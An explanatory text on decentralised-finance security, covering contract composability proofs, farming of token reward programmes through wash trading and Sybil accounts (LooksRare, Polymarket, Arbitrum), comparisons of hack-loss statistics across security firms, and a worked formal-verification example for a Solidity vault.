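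Nobody can check a contract against every program that might ever exist, and even the existing programs are too many to check. With n contracts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ combinations. Within each combination, t transactions can run in t! orders. The *Clockwork Finance* software could search every order for blocks with up to nine relevant transactions, which is 362,880 orders before shortcuts. For larger blocks it tried 400,000 orders at random. It accepted inserted transactions only if they fitted templates supplied by its users and did not create a new contract.

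An incomplete search helps attackers more than defenders. In over 90% of the blocks tested, trying 1% of the possible transaction orderings was enough to find about 70% of the extractable value. An attacker could profit from that partial result, but a developer who wants to show that no profit exists has to check the remaining orderings too.

A proof can sometimes replace the search. *A formal framework for the economic security of DeFi compositions* shows that, if an attacker has unlimited money, a contract that calls no other contracts always passes the non-interference test. A contract that calls others and passes will keep passing whatever else people deploy, provided that it and everything it relies on treat all callers alike. This is because a new contract could then do nothing to them that the attacker could not do directly.

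A safety guarantee lasts longer if it assumes the attacker has unlimited money. Suppose an exchange gives 10 units of token A for 1 unit of token B, although a unit of each is worth the same, and the attacker has no B. The exchange looks safe until someone deploys an airdrop of B, which the attacker can claim and trade for a profit of 9. A check that assumes unlimited money reveals the flaw before the airdrop exists.

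Read literally, the requirement to treat all callers alike excludes any contract that keeps a separate balance for each caller, as lenders do. The proof also doesn't cover a dependency whose owner can replace its code, because the owner may change the code after the check.

Most developers therefore use partial remedies. A lender can accept only tokens whose code its developers have read, and can put locks on price functions as well as on withdrawals. Wango and colleagues review several ways to exclude borrowed tokens from votes. A project can count only tokens that people held before the vote was announced, though this shuts out newcomers. It can also require voters to lock up their tokens, which flash borrowers cannot do because they must return the tokens within the same transaction. Curve gives more votes to people who lock tokens for longer, up to four years, which leaves long-standing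 holders with most of the power.

After the theft, Beanstalk added a multisig wallet, which acts only when several designated people sign. A flash loan cannot buy their signatures, but users have to trust the signers, and an attacker who steals enough of their keys can sign for them, as happened at Ronin.

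## How are token reward programmes farmed when the code has no bug?

Many projects give away their own tokens to attract users, and the contracts that do this usually work as designed. But a contract cannot measure whether someone likes an exchange or will still use it next year. It can only reward what the ledger records, such as deposits, trades and active accounts. Some people, known as farmers, produce this activity only to collect the tokens, which is a form of specification gaming.

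Tokens suit a new project with no revenue because it can create them for almost nothing, and they have a market price as long as buyers expect the project to succeed. Most programmes take one of these forms:

| Programme | What the code pays for | What the project wants | How farmers imitate it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liquidity mining | Tokens deposited in a pool, for as long as they stay | A lasting supply of money that makes trading cheaper | Mercenary liquidity: deposits that leave when the reward falls |
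| Trading rewards | A trader's share of the day's volume | People who want to trade there | Wash trading: selling to oneself |
| Airdrop | Past activity, counted per account | Many committed users | Sybil accounts: one person posing as many |

### How much empty trading a reward can support

Suppose a marketplace gives out tokens worth R dollars a day, divided in proportion to each trader's share of the day's volume V, and charges a fee of f per dollar traded. A dollar of volume earns R / V and costs f, so selling something to oneself is profitable as long as

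V < R / f.

If a programme pays out 1 million dollars a day in rewards and trades carry a 2% fee, fees equal rewards once volume reaches 50 million dollars a day, and farming is no longer profitable beyond that point. All of that volume can be wash trades, which involve no real change of owner. Honest trades also count towards the 50 million, so they leave less room for wash trades.

Farmers get closer to the limit when there are more of them. Each extra trade reduces the reward on a farmer's own earlier trades, so a farmer with a large share of the volume stops early. If n equally placed farmers compete and nobody else trades, their total volume settles at (n − 1) / n of the limit. Two farmers trade 25 million dollars in total, and each pays 250,000 in fees to collect 500,000. Ten farmers trade 45 million in total and pay nine-tenths of the reward back to the marketplace in fees.

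### LooksRare

LooksRare, a marketplace for NFTs (tokens that each represent a unique item, usually a digital artwork), opened on 10 January 2022 with this formula. According to CoinDesk's *One Day After Launch, OpenSea Competitor LooksRare Sells Over $100M in NFTs* (2022), it gave buyers and sellers 2,866,500 of its LOOKS tokens a day, worth about 10.3 million dollars at $3.58 each. With a 2% fee, the rewards exceeded the fees until daily volume reached about 513 million dollars. Volume in the first 24 hours was 105 million dollars, so each dollar traded earned nearly 10 cents in tokens and cost 2 cents in fees.

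Many NFT collections also charge a 5% to 10% royalty on every sale, which would have raised the cost to between 7 and 12 cents. Collections without royalties, such as Meebits, were among the most popular on LooksRare, and Meebits available for 3.5 ETH or less sold there for as much as 30 ETH. *The Dark Side of NFTs* (2023) finds that wash trading of NFTs peaked on 11 January 2022, the day after LooksRare launched.

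La Morgia, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *A Game of NFTs*, searched Ethereum's NFT transfers up to 18 January 2022 for NFTs that moved in a closed loop among a few accounts. They counted a loop as wash trading if there was further evidence of collusion, such as the accounts receiving their money from one source or later sending it to one place. By this measure, wash trading made up 84.79% of LooksRare's volume, or $3.32 billion of $3.91 billion. The share was 0.49% at OpenSea, the largest marketplace, which paid no trading rewards. LooksRare's total volume averaged about $435 million a day over its first nine days, roughly four-fifths of the limit.

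In one case, two accounts sold the same NFT back and forth eight times in less than an hour, for a total of 5,734 ETH. They paid 114.65 ETH to LooksRare and 0.36 ETH in gas, and claimed 388,641 LOOKS worth about $1.49 million, for a profit of about $1.1 million. If the tokens came from a single day's rewards, the pair received 13.6% of them, which implies a total volume of only about $143 million that day, before most of their competitors had arrived.

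Later operations should have earned much less. La Morgia and colleagues report that 365 of 457 operations on LooksRare were profitable, with a total gain of 417 million dollars. That total cannot be right if LooksRare paid out what it had announced, because it would have distributed 25.8 million LOOKS over nine days, worth less than 100 million dollars at the prices above. The researchers credited each operation with the next claim made by the accounts involved, so they probably counted a claim several times when it covered several operations. The proportion of profitable operations is probably too high for the same reason. The wash traders' share of the rewards would have been worth around 80 million dollars, and they paid about 66 million in fees, which leaves a profit of 12 to 18 million. Most of the reward therefore went back to the marketplace, as expected from the formula.

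LooksRare's team had warned in its documentation that wash traders might pay more in fees than they earned, because the daily reward was fixed. That was true once volume reached the break-even level, R / f, but below that level it was profitable to add more. Volume fell when LooksRare reduced the reward. The team's post for 1 April, which Fortune (2022) reproduces, lists 1,361,587.5 LOOKS in rewards, 47.5% of the original number, and 1,030 ETH in fees. Each was worth 3.4 million dollars, so trading had reached break-even, at about 170 million dollars a day if the fee was still 2%. *Non-fungible token transactions* (2022) reports that many people continued to farm after LooksRare raised its fees and limited the daily reward. Both changes lower the break-even volume but don't bring it to zero.

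The fee in the formula is the farmer's net cost. LooksRare distributed its fees to people who had staked (deposited) LOOKS, so a farmer with a fifth of the staked tokens got back a fifth of every fee, which raised the break-even volume by a quarter.

Rewards do not always attract this much farming. Rarible, another marketplace that paid by volume, had only 2.62% wash trading, although 107 of the 113 wash trading operations there made money.

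### Polymarket, where trading was free

Polymarket is an exchange for contracts that pay one dollar if a stated event happens, such as a team winning a championship. It charged no trading fee, so fees did not limit trading done only to inflate volume. It did not pay for volume either, but many users expected it to issue a token one day and give it to people who had traded. Anyone could open as many accounts as they liked without proving their identity.

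Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, analysed every trade there from November 2022 to October 2025. Closing a position quickly proves little, since ordinary arbitrageurs do it all day, but arbitrageurs trade with strangers and wash traders mostly trade with each other. The researchers therefore gave each account a starting score for how regularly it closed its positions, then repeatedly averaged that score with its trading partners' scores, weighted by volume. With x₀ for the starting scores and B for the table of who traded with whom, the scores settle at the solution of

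x = ½ (x₀ + Bx).

One analysis of Polymarket flagged a trade if both sides scored above a threshold of at least 0.8. The flagged trades covered nearly 25% of all volume and 14% of accounts. Their share peaked at almost 60% of weekly volume in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back at about 20% in early October, the month Polymarket confirmed it would issue a token.

In one Polymarket election market, two accounts passed 7,291 shares back and forth 90 times in half an hour. Other farmers bought and sold shares that cost a fraction of a cent. Polymarket tended to report volume in shares as if it were dollars, so 1,000 dollars of shares at a tenth of a cent each appeared as a million dollars of volume. The main drawback was that a stranger's order sometimes came between the farmer's own trades, leaving the farmer with an unwanted position. Taken together, the farming accounts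 typically lost money on their trades.

Sirolly and colleagues stress that nobody can confirm which trades were fake. Their method missed at least one obvious case, an account that sold about 12,000 shares and bought them back 280 times in one market, each time with three new partner accounts. It did the same in a second market, and its 1,811 partners across the two markets were all created within 18 minutes. The method may also have flagged some honest traders. Fortune (2025) reported that the paper had not been peer reviewed, that the researchers do not suggest Polymarket was responsible, and that the company said it was reviewing the study. The motive is also inferred. An expected airdrop fits the pattern, but Polymarket also ranked markets on its home page by recent volume, so some people may have traded with themselves to get a market noticed.

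### When it pays to split into many accounts

Wash traders use several accounts because many exchanges don't let an account trade with itself. Airdrop farmers use them because of the shape of the reward. Let r(x) be the payment to an account with activity x. Someone with 100 units of activity can keep it in one account or divide it:

| Reward per account | One account | 4 accounts of 25 | 25 accounts of 4 |
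| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear: x | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Concave: 10√x | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| Capped: x, up to 25 | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| Convex: x² / 100 | 100 | 25 | 4 |

Suppose a programme pays r(x) to an account with activity x. If r is linear, splitting the activity across several accounts makes no difference. If r is concave and r(0) = 0, then r(x / n) is at least r(x) / n, so n accounts together never earn less than one. A linear reward with a cap is one example. If r is convex instead, the inequality reverses and people can earn more by merging their accounts.

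A fixed minimum payment also encourages farmers to use many accounts. If an account costs m to qualify and receives F, a farmer with n accounts earns n(F − m). As long as F exceeds m, each added account increases the profit until the project catches the farmer or the tokens run out.

The airdrop by Arbitrum, a cheaper network built on Ethereum, paid between 625 and 10,250 tokens per account, according to Messias, Yaish and Livshits (2023), in *Airdrops*. Seventeen accounts with the minimum therefore received more than the most active user on the network could get with one. The analytics company Nansen, which helped design the airdrop, gives examples of an account that qualified with just over ten transactions in two separate months and another that made over 100 transactions in nine months and moved more than 250,000 dollars.

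Arbitrum had a good reason for the cap, since its tokens carry votes and it wanted to spread those votes widely. A convex reward would have discouraged splitting by giving most of the votes to the richest users. A linear reward would also have favoured the rich and encouraged people to inflate their activity instead. Any reward that favours small users over large ones gives large users a reason to pose as small ones, unless the project can tell who is behind each account.

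### Filters for Sybil accounts

Arbitrum used the public record of transfers to look for accounts controlled by the same person. Its researchers linked accounts that had sent each other money, received their first ether from the same place or sent their last ether to the same place. They treated large clusters, typically of more than 20 accounts, as one person. Of about 2.3 million accounts that had moved money to the network, 625,143 qualified for the airdrop and about 135,000 were excluded as Sybils. Barthere, an analyst at Nansen, told The Block that more than a million of the accounts had done all their trading within two days.

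An outside audit by X-explore and WuBlockchain found that another 148,595 Sybil accounts had received 21.8% of the tokens. If the audit is right, the filter missed more than half of the Sybil accounts. The farmers avoided direct links between their accounts by funding them through exchanges. The filter ignored transfers from exchanges because thousands of unrelated customers share those addresses. In one batch, 2,997 accounts each withdrew about 0.00115 ETH, or two dollars, from Binance within five days. They received 1.83 million tokens in total, roughly the minimum payment for each account. Other farmers kept their clusters below 20 accounts, or collected their money in one place only after Arbitrum had recorded everyone's activity.

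The auditors also classed 279,328 recipients as sharing an owner with another recipient. These accounts held almost 48% of the tokens, but not all of them belonged to farmers, because many people have two or three wallets for ordinary reasons.

LayerZero, whose messaging system Kelp used, let farmers keep 15% of their tokens if they reported their own accounts before its airdrop. A farmer who stays silent, and loses everything if caught, keeps on average 1 − p of the tokens, where p is the probability of being caught. Reporting was therefore the better choice only for farmers who put that probability above 85%. LayerZero also paid a bounty to the first person to report a given Sybil account. Reports had to cover at least 20 accounts and explain the method, which discouraged careless accusations but again left small clusters alone.

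How many Sybils a project finds depends largely on how strict its filter is. Polk's *Linea Airdrop Sybil Detection* describes a filter that Nansen built for Linea, another network on Ethereum. It first flagged 50.45% of 1,297,203 accounts, all of which had already passed an identity check. The analysts then relaxed it to avoid punishing people with several wallets, which lowered the share to 39.85% and spared 137,483 accounts. They chose to tolerate small farmers, and Linea let people dispute decisions.

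Such appeals provide some of the best evidence on false positives. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) used data from a Binance airdrop and counted a suspect as a Sybil only if the owner had not appealed or had lost the appeal. This is stricter than trusting an algorithm, but an honest user with little at stake may not bother to appeal. *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (2022) criticises several projects for disqualifying accounts on a list made for an earlier airdrop by the bridge Hop, because accounts run by hand often leave too little evidence to prove who owns them. The Arbitrum Foundation also used data from Hop, so a mistake on one list could exclude someone from several airdrops.

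### Deposits that leave with the reward

Liquidity mining needs no fake accounts or fake trades. The deposits are real, and the question is whether they stay. Suppose a pool earns F dollars a year in trading fees and the project adds rewards worth R. Depositors can earn a return of r elsewhere at similar risk. They will keep adding money until the pool pays no more than that, so total deposits D settle at

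D = (R + F) / r.

If the pool pays 10 million dollars in rewards and 2 million in fees, and depositors can earn 5% elsewhere, it will attract 240 million dollars. When the rewards end, the fees provide a 5% return on only 40 million, and depositors can withdraw the rest within minutes. The project is betting that the larger pool will attract more traders in the meantime. If fees have grown to 6 million by then, 120 million dollars will stay.

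*On Liquidity Mining for Uniswap v3* (2021) assumes that depositors mainly want to maximise their rewards. *Gasp* (2026) describes an exchange that tries to keep depositors by paying very little for the first few days and more than 90% of the full rate within two weeks. This discourages people who move their money every few days, but a farmer who stays for a month loses little.

A compulsory lock-up would stop early withdrawals, but depositors who cannot leave if the project gets into trouble will want a higher return. If they require 8% instead of 5%, the same 12 million dollars attracts 150 million in deposits instead of 240 million, and when the lock-up ends they must again choose whether to stay or leave. Messias and colleagues think locking airdropped tokens might reduce quick sales, but they leave the question to future work.

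In nine large airdrops of tokens that were not locked, the share that recipients sent to an exchange in their first transfer ranged from 13.56% for dYdX to 65.75% for Lido, a staking service. Among 1inch recipients who sent tokens to an exchange, the median time before they did so was under two hours. The paper concludes that recipients sold most of the tokens, but the share was above half in only two of the nine cases, and one of those, Lido's, had just 516 recipients. Recipients who sell may also stay. Someone can sell their Arbitrum tokens the same day and continue to use the network, which charges its fees in ether.

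### Whether farming is an acceptable price

Defenders of these programmes argue that a new exchange or network is useless while it is empty, so a project may have to pay some farmers to attract real users. Messias and colleagues summarise a model by Yaish and Livshits that supports this under certain conditions. In the model, farmers can qualify more cheaply than honest users but benefit less from the service itself. If the project pays a fixed amount per account, its costs have no limit. If it divides a fixed total B equally among accounts, it never pays more than B, and farmers stop adding accounts at about B / m, when each account's share has fallen to the cost m of creating it. The farmers' activity can then attract honest users who would otherwise have chosen a competitor.

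Farming can still benefit a protocol if farmers supply something that honest users want. Deposits made only to earn rewards can do this, because a larger pool gives every trader a better price. Wash trading, as Sirolly and colleagues point out, adds neither liquidity nor information to a market, and it misleads anyone who takes volume as a sign of how many people are willing to trade at a price. LooksRare still had about 600 million dollars of trades in its first nine days that La Morgia and colleagues did not flag as wash trades. It paid roughly 16 cents in tokens for each of those dollars, though it recovered much of this in fees, and some of the trades were probably wash trades that the method missed.

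Arbitrum's airdrop in March 2023 is the best evidence in defence of token reward programmes. The value deposited on the network rose by more than 50% and stayed there. Nobody could have made those deposits to qualify for that airdrop, because only activity before 6 February counted. The number of active accounts also stayed 50% higher, but transactions per account fell to less than three-quarters of their earlier level, and the ratio of Arbitrum's fee income to that of its rival Optimism fell from 1.96 to 1.74.

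Messias and colleagues also note that other networks grew as much at the time without an airdrop, and they conclude that airdrops alone may not produce lasting growth. But one of those networks was ZKsync Era, where people were already farming in the hope of a future airdrop. This weakens the comparison, because ZKsync's growth may also have come from an expected reward. One farmer there ran more than 20,000 accounts and built a fake exchange for them to trade on.

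A project can also pay for something it would have had anyway. *dYdX* (2023), a review of the dYdX exchange's payments to traders who supply its liquidity, found that its bitcoin and ether markets recovered within two minutes of a major economic announcement. The review concluded that the exchange did not need to keep paying for passive liquidity in such mature markets. The payments also did not closely match useful work, since one account supplied 15% of the volume but received 4.67% of the rewards.

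A controlled experiment would help, but randomly leaving some accounts out of an airdrop would not work well if the same farmer had accounts in both groups. Liquidity mining would be easier to test, because a project could choose at random which of its pools to reward, then compare deposits and fees in the rewarded and unrewarded pools a few months after the rewards had stopped.

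## How much has been lost, and to which kinds of flaw?

Counts of stolen cryptocurrency rarely include tokens that projects lose to farmers, because those tokens were not stolen. Security firms, journalists and researchers compile these counts from announcements and the public ledger. The counts include many thefts that involve no flaw in a contract, such as those made with stolen keys. Totals for the same period can differ by a factor of two or more, so a total is hard to interpret without knowing which losses it includes.

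### The first academic count

*SoK* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022), a different survey from the 2021 one with the same short title, is the standard academic baseline. It covers 181 DeFi incidents on Ethereum and a rival network, BNB Smart Chain, in the four years to April 2022. Victims lost at least 3.24 billion dollars.

The researchers allowed an incident to have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Of the 181 incidents, contract code was a cause in 77 (42%), the design of the service in 73 (40%), something outside the contracts, such as keys or operators, in 56 (30%), and the network in 4 (2%). An example of a design flaw is reading a price that one buyer can move. Among the narrower types, the researchers found a missing check or piece of logic in 44 incidents, a manipulated on-chain price in 28, a stolen key or wallet in 22 and reentrancy in 12.

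### Counts for 2025 and 2026

The *2025 Yearly Security Report* (2025) from Hacken, a blockchain security firm, counts phishing and rug pulls (projects whose founders run off with the deposits) as well as hacks. Hacken's *2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026) and *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026) continue with quarterly counts. *2025 Skynet Hack3D* (2025) and *Hack3D* (2026), from CertiK, another security firm, include many more small incidents. Beyer's *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) uses 218 incidents from January 2022 to March 2026, taken from the archive of Rekt, a news site. Beyer, who works for an auditing firm, left out rug pulls and any figure that did not look like the amount stolen.

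Protos' *Crypto hackers snatch over $1B in 68 incidents this year* (2026) is a journalists' count up to late April. Coin Insider's *Crypto Hack Losses Fall 95.9% to $268.8 Million in November* reports PeckShield's monthly estimates and notes that nobody has independently verified them. The smart contract list from OWASP (2026), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software flaws, has the narrowest scope. It draws on 122 incidents from 2025, according to Zealynx's *OWASP Smart Contract Top 10*.

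| Counter and period | Scope | Total loss | Incidents | Contract flaws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beyer, 2025 | Rekt's archive, without rug pulls | $2.36bn | 59 | Not given by year |
| Hacken, 2025 | Hacks, phishing and rug pulls | $4.00bn | Not given | $512m |
| CertiK, 2025 | Code vulnerabilities only | $555m | 240 | All |
| OWASP, 2025 | Contract losses only | $905m | 122 | All |
| Hacken, first quarter 2026 | Hacks and phishing | $483m | 44 | $86m in 28 incidents |
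| Hacken, second quarter 2026 | Hacks and phishing | $764m | 67 | $88m in 44 incidents |
| Hacken, third quarter 2026 | Hacks and phishing | $1.18bn | 107 | $228m in 71 incidents |
| CertiK, first half 2026 | Hacks, scams and exploits | $1.32bn | 344 | $152m in 204 incidents |
| Protos, to late April 2026 | Mostly losses above $100,000 | $1.08bn | At least 68 | Not given |
| PeckShield, October 2026 | Major hacks, including exchanges | $6.48bn | 56 | Not given |
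| PeckShield, November 2026 | Major hacks, including a bank | $269m | 64 | Not given |

October's total comes almost entirely from a breach at Binance on 29 October, which affected about 6.3 billion dollars. Binance is a company that holds its customers' coins, so this was not a DeFi loss. Without it, October's total is about 180 million dollars, less than November's.

Hacken puts 2025 losses from contract flaws at 512 million dollars, and CertiK puts them at 555 million. Another annual count, published by the exchange MEXC, gives 556 million from 62 contract exploits, about a quarter as many exploits as CertiK counted. The OWASP list is based on a much higher figure, 905 million. Part of the difference may come from access control failures, which OWASP counts as contract flaws and Hacken mostly puts in a separate category.

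### Why the totals disagree

The largest gaps between loss estimates come from differences in scope. *Empirical Review of Smart Contract and DeFi Security* (Qian, Cao and colleagues, 2023) cites a database that records 77.1 billion dollars in DeFi losses, almost 24 times the figure from Zhou and colleagues, but it covers a longer period and includes scams. Hacken's total for 2025 is 1.64 billion dollars higher than Beyer's and includes 1.27 billion from phishing and rug pulls. PeckShield's November figure includes about 133 million dollars stolen from the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, which the thieves moved to other banks and may only later have converted into cryptocurrency.

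Including smaller incidents raises the number of incidents far more than the total loss. CertiK's median loss in the first half of 2026 was $138,703, so the smaller half of its 344 incidents lost at most 172 × $138,703, or about $24 million, which is less than 2% of the total. CertiK counted three times as many incidents as Hacken over those six months but only about 6% more in losses.

Estimates of the same theft also differ. Li and colleagues put the attack on the investment service PancakeBunny at 200 million dollars, while Zhou and colleagues put the attacker's profit at 45 million. For the bridge Poly Network, Li and colleagues list a loss of 26 million and Qian and colleagues list 611 million, a gap too wide for the choice of exchange rate to explain. In June 2026 the operator of a trading bot claimed a loss of 15 million dollars, and Hacken used that figure, although independent checks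 had verified only about 7.5 million. When attackers create new tokens and sell them, the price collapses, so multiplying the number of tokens by the earlier price overstates what they can collect.

Most headline totals include money that was later returned, though some counts, such as Oosthoek (2021), subtract it. CertiK (2026) gives losses of $1.28 billion for the third quarter of 2026 before recoveries and $879 million after them. In an extreme case, the Cronos rollback reduced a loss of $120 million to about $9 million. CertiK's adjusted losses can still be too low, because CertiK also subtracts frozen funds, which victims may never get back. Binance covered its customers' losses from its own reserves, so the customers were repaid but the company still lost the money.

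The date assigned to a theft can change a quarter's total. Hacken first counted the theft of 285 million dollars from Drift, a Solana exchange, in the first quarter of 2026, then moved it to the second because it happened on 1 April. Its reports also imply two different totals for 2024. The quarterly figures add up to 2.46 billion dollars, but according to the annual report, losses were 1.15 billion higher in 2025, which implies a 2024 total of about 2.85 billion.

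A few very large thefts make up much of every total. The eight largest incidents in Beyer's data account for 50.6% of all losses over more than four years, and the twenty largest for 71.4%. In CertiK's data for the first half of 2026, the mean loss was 3.8 million dollars, about 28 times the median. So a year's total depends mostly on whether anyone carried out a huge theft that year.

### Losses by type of flaw

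Beyer assigns one main cause to each incident, and Hacken breaks down contract losses for the second quarter of 2026. The classes below are matched as closely as their labels allow, and the table omits a few small ones:

| Cause | Beyer, January 2022 to March 2026: incidents | Loss | Hacken, second quarter 2026: incidents | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keys, phishing and suppliers | 64 | $3,648m | 21 | $674.9m |
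| Bridges and message checks | 6 | $1,109m | 7 | $32.8m |
| Access control | 30 | $994m | 3 | $3.3m |
| Price manipulation | 43 | $666m | 3 | $1.4m |
| Logic errors | 37 | $298m | 11 | $28.5m |
| Arithmetic | 7 | $288m | 3 | $0.3m |
| Flash loans | 5 | $266m | No such class | |
| Reentrancy | 14 | $256m | 2 | $0.07m |
| Attacks on votes | 5 | $206m | No such class | |

Many of the entries depend heavily on a single incident. Cetus lost 223 million dollars, more than three-quarters of the arithmetic losses. Phishing accounts for 1,511 million dollars of the first row, of which 1,440 million came from Bybit, an exchange robbed in early 2025, and 71 million from eleven other incidents. Without Bybit, keys and phishing together fall from 44% of all losses to 31%.

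The Bybit theft also shows how much the losses attributed to each kind of flaw depend on classification. Beyer classifies it as phishing, Hacken as access control and CertiK as supply chain. Each label fits part of the attack, because the attackers went through a supplier, deceived the people who had to sign and gained control of the exchange's wallet. This choice of label alone creates a difference of more than a billion dollars in phishing losses across the three firms' reports.

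The term "access control" is especially confusing because sources use it differently. In Beyer's table and on the OWASP list, it mainly means code that lets the wrong person call a function. In Hacken's annual report, where it accounts for 53% of losses in 2025, it mostly means stolen keys and compromised signers. Hacken's second-quarter report also counts the $6.7 million TrustedVolumes exploit as an operational failure, although the cause was a missing check in the code that let an attacker add their own approved signer.

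The biggest borderline case is Kelp DAO. Hacken treats the forged burn as an operational failure, which leaves contract flaws with 11% of the quarter's losses. If Kelp's choice of a single verifier counted as a flaw in the bridge's design, that share would be about 50%. CertiK says that Kelp and Drift drove its "wallet compromise" losses, but the two thefts total $576 million and the category totals only $444.5 million. CertiK must have put at least one of them in another category.

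Beyer's bridge class excludes some of the largest bridge thefts. Wormhole and Nomad appear under "signature and replay", but the table above counts them as bridge thefts. Ronin must be classed under stolen keys, because its loss of 624 million dollars is more than the total for the original bridge class. With Ronin included, bridges account for at least 1.73 billion dollars, or 22% of everything lost. The flash loan class overlaps with the others, since a flash loan only supplies the money to exploit some other flaw.

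The OWASP list for 2026 ranks access control first, business logic second, price manipulation third and flash loan attacks fourth. BlockEden.xyz's forum post *OWASP 2026 Rankings Are Out* says that reentrancy is eighth and that business logic caused about 63.8 million of the 905 million dollars lost. Business logic is second on the list but accounts for only about 7% of the losses, so the list does not rank flaws by money lost. OWASP combines incidents with survey answers and describes the result as a forecast of the coming year's risks.

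### Losses relative to assets held

A loss of 100 million dollars is less alarming in a market that holds 100 billion than in one that holds 1 billion. Zhou and colleagues compare four years of losses with the money each type of service held on one day, 6 August 2022:

| Type of service | Lost, 2018 to 2022 | Held in August 2022 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment services ("yield farming") | $868m | $9.2bn | 9.4% |
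| Bridges | $860m | $11.4bn | 7.5% |
| Lenders | $485m | $18.2bn | 2.7% |
| Exchanges | $450m | $27.7bn | 1.6% |

The order is more reliable than the percentages. All services together held about 68 billion dollars that day, and the total loss of 3.24 billion is 4.8% of that amount but only 1.3% of the December 2021 peak of 253 billion. The survey's losses by type add up to 3.98 billion over 189 incidents, which is more than the total loss, so some incidents probably count under two types.

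A more recent analysis of five years of hacks by Pigi Finance puts the loss at 3.37% of DeFi assets a year, according to Protos. The figure excludes bridges, centralised exchanges, drained wallets and phishing. An average loss of that size would take about two-thirds of the return on a deposit earning 5%. But a five-year average doesn't show whether the rate has fallen, so it can't be used to judge whether contracts have become safer.

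### Has contract code become safer?

Many people in the industry believe that code has become more secure, and that attackers have therefore moved on to keys, employees and suppliers. Mitchell Amador of Immunefi, a firm that runs rewards for reporting bugs, says protocol security has "improved dramatically", and Protos reports that the average loss per incident is well below its 2022 peak. In Hacken's count for the second quarter of 2026, operational failures caused 88% of losses, and reentrancy cost only $70,000. Reentrancy's share of the flaws that auditors report also fell, from about 6% in 2022 to about 3% in 2025. CertiK found that more than 47% of the money lost to code vulnerabilities in 2025 was recovered or frozen, which Hacken says rarely happens when thieves use stolen keys.

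Over a longer period, however, Hacken's own figures show contract flaws causing a growing share of losses, from 10.8% in 2024 to 12.8% in 2025 and 16.6% in the first three quarters of 2026. The share caused by access control failures fell from 60.3% in 2024 to 53.0% in 2025. Contract flaws had cost about 402 million dollars in 2026 by the end of the third quarter, more than three-quarters of their total for 2025. The number of contract exploits rose from 28 in the first quarter to 44 in the second and 71 in the third. Some of that rise may reflect better monitoring, as Protos points out, and the median loss in the third quarter was only 670,000 dollars.

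A single exploit can determine whether losses appear to rise or fall between two quarters. Hacken reports that contract losses fell by two-thirds, from 263 million dollars in the second quarter of 2025 to 88 million in the same quarter of 2026. Without the Cetus exploit, the 2025 figure is about 40 million, so losses from all other contract flaws roughly doubled.

Smart contracts' share of total losses is a poor measure of their safety. If contracts lose $500 million every year and thieves take another $1 billion from an exchange, the contracts' share falls even though their code is no safer. The Bybit theft alone lowered the share in 2025 from about 20% to 12.8%.

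There is also little sign that attackers have moved from exploiting contracts to stealing keys. Stolen keys already featured in 12% of the incidents that Zhou and colleagues collected, and Ronin lost its keys in March 2022. Hacken attributes about 52% of all losses in 2025 to North Korean groups, and says that every theft it has attributed to them in recent years relied on deceiving people. These groups did not switch from contract exploits, because they were not using them. A better description is that a few well-organised groups have been stealing larger sums by deception while other attackers continue to exploit contracts.

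Comparing audited and unaudited projects gives some evidence that care helps. Zhou and colleagues found that attackers had hit 4.1% of audited projects (23 of 563) and 15.5% of unaudited ones (33 of 213). They call this a rough approximation, and projects that pay for an audit probably take more care in other ways too. Beyer's data include 105 incidents at audited projects, with losses of about 4.3 billion dollars, but these do not show that the audits failed. The 1.67 billion dollars that audited projects lost in 2025 must include Bybit's loss, because all the other incidents that year add up to less. An audit of contract code does not examine how an exchange's staff approve transactions.

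Old code remains a risk even if new projects are more careful. CertiK found that a growing proportion of the contracts attacked in 2026 were more than a year old. Projects that release a new version often remove the old contracts from their websites, but anyone can still call those contracts, and some still hold users' money. The exchange Raydium had disabled deposits into its old contracts only on its website, and an attacker who called them directly took 1.34 million dollars. Thetanuts lost 2.1 million dollars through an old vault whose logic nobody had reviewed since its first audit. Balancer, an established exchange that several firms had audited, lost 128 million dollars in 2025 through a rounding error.

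## Can a Solidity contract be proved safe?

Formal verification proves that a program satisfies a written specification for every possible input, whereas a test shows only that the program worked on the inputs somebody tried. The proof covers only what the specification includes. In 2022, Balancer's developers, who had also paid for audits, had the security company Certora prove that one kind of Balancer pool obeyed certain rules. Three years later, a rounding error that broke none of those rules cost the exchange over 120 million dollars.

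### A vault and its specification

For example, a small contract might invest tokens for its depositors. It records the number of tokens it holds as A, the total number of shares as S, and each user's shares as s(u). The first depositor gets one share per token. Solidity has no fractions, so every division drops the remainder.

| Function | Condition | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `deposit(a)` | The caller pays in a tokens | A rises by a; S and the caller's shares rise by m = aS / A, rounded down |
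| `withdraw(k)` | The caller has at least k shares | S and the caller's shares fall by k; the vault pays out p = kA / S tokens, rounded down, and A falls by p |
| `transfer(k, v)` | The caller has at least k shares | The caller's shares fall by k and v's rise by k |
| `earn(a)` | Someone pays in a tokens | A rises by a, so every share gains value |

The specification has three rules:

1. All users' shares add up to S.
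2. The vault's tokens cover everyone's claims, so the sum of s(u) × A / S is at most A.
3. No caller withdraws more than their share. A withdrawal of k shares pays at most kA / S, which is the same as saying that it never lowers the value of the remaining shares, A / S.

The proof works by induction. The rules hold for a new vault, where everything is zero. The next step is to show that if the rules hold in some state, they still hold after any caller runs any function with any amount. They therefore hold after every sequence of transactions, however long.

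The first rule holds because `deposit` adds m to both one user's shares and S, `withdraw` subtracts k from both, `transfer` moves k between users, and `earn` changes neither. The second rule follows from the first, because if the shares add up to S, the claims add up to A before rounding down. For the third, p is at most kA / S because the division rounds down, so the vault keeps at least A − kA / S = A(S − k) / S tokens for the other S − k shares, and each is still worth at least A / S. The same argument shows that a deposit never lowers the value of existing shares.

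Suppose that `transfer` reads both balances first, then writes the caller's balance minus k, then the recipient's balance plus k. This works whenever the caller and recipient are different addresses. If a user with 5 shares sends 5 to their own address, the function writes 0 and then 10, doubling the user's shares while S stays at 5. The attempt to prove the first rule fails on this case, which a programmer testing with two accounts would miss.

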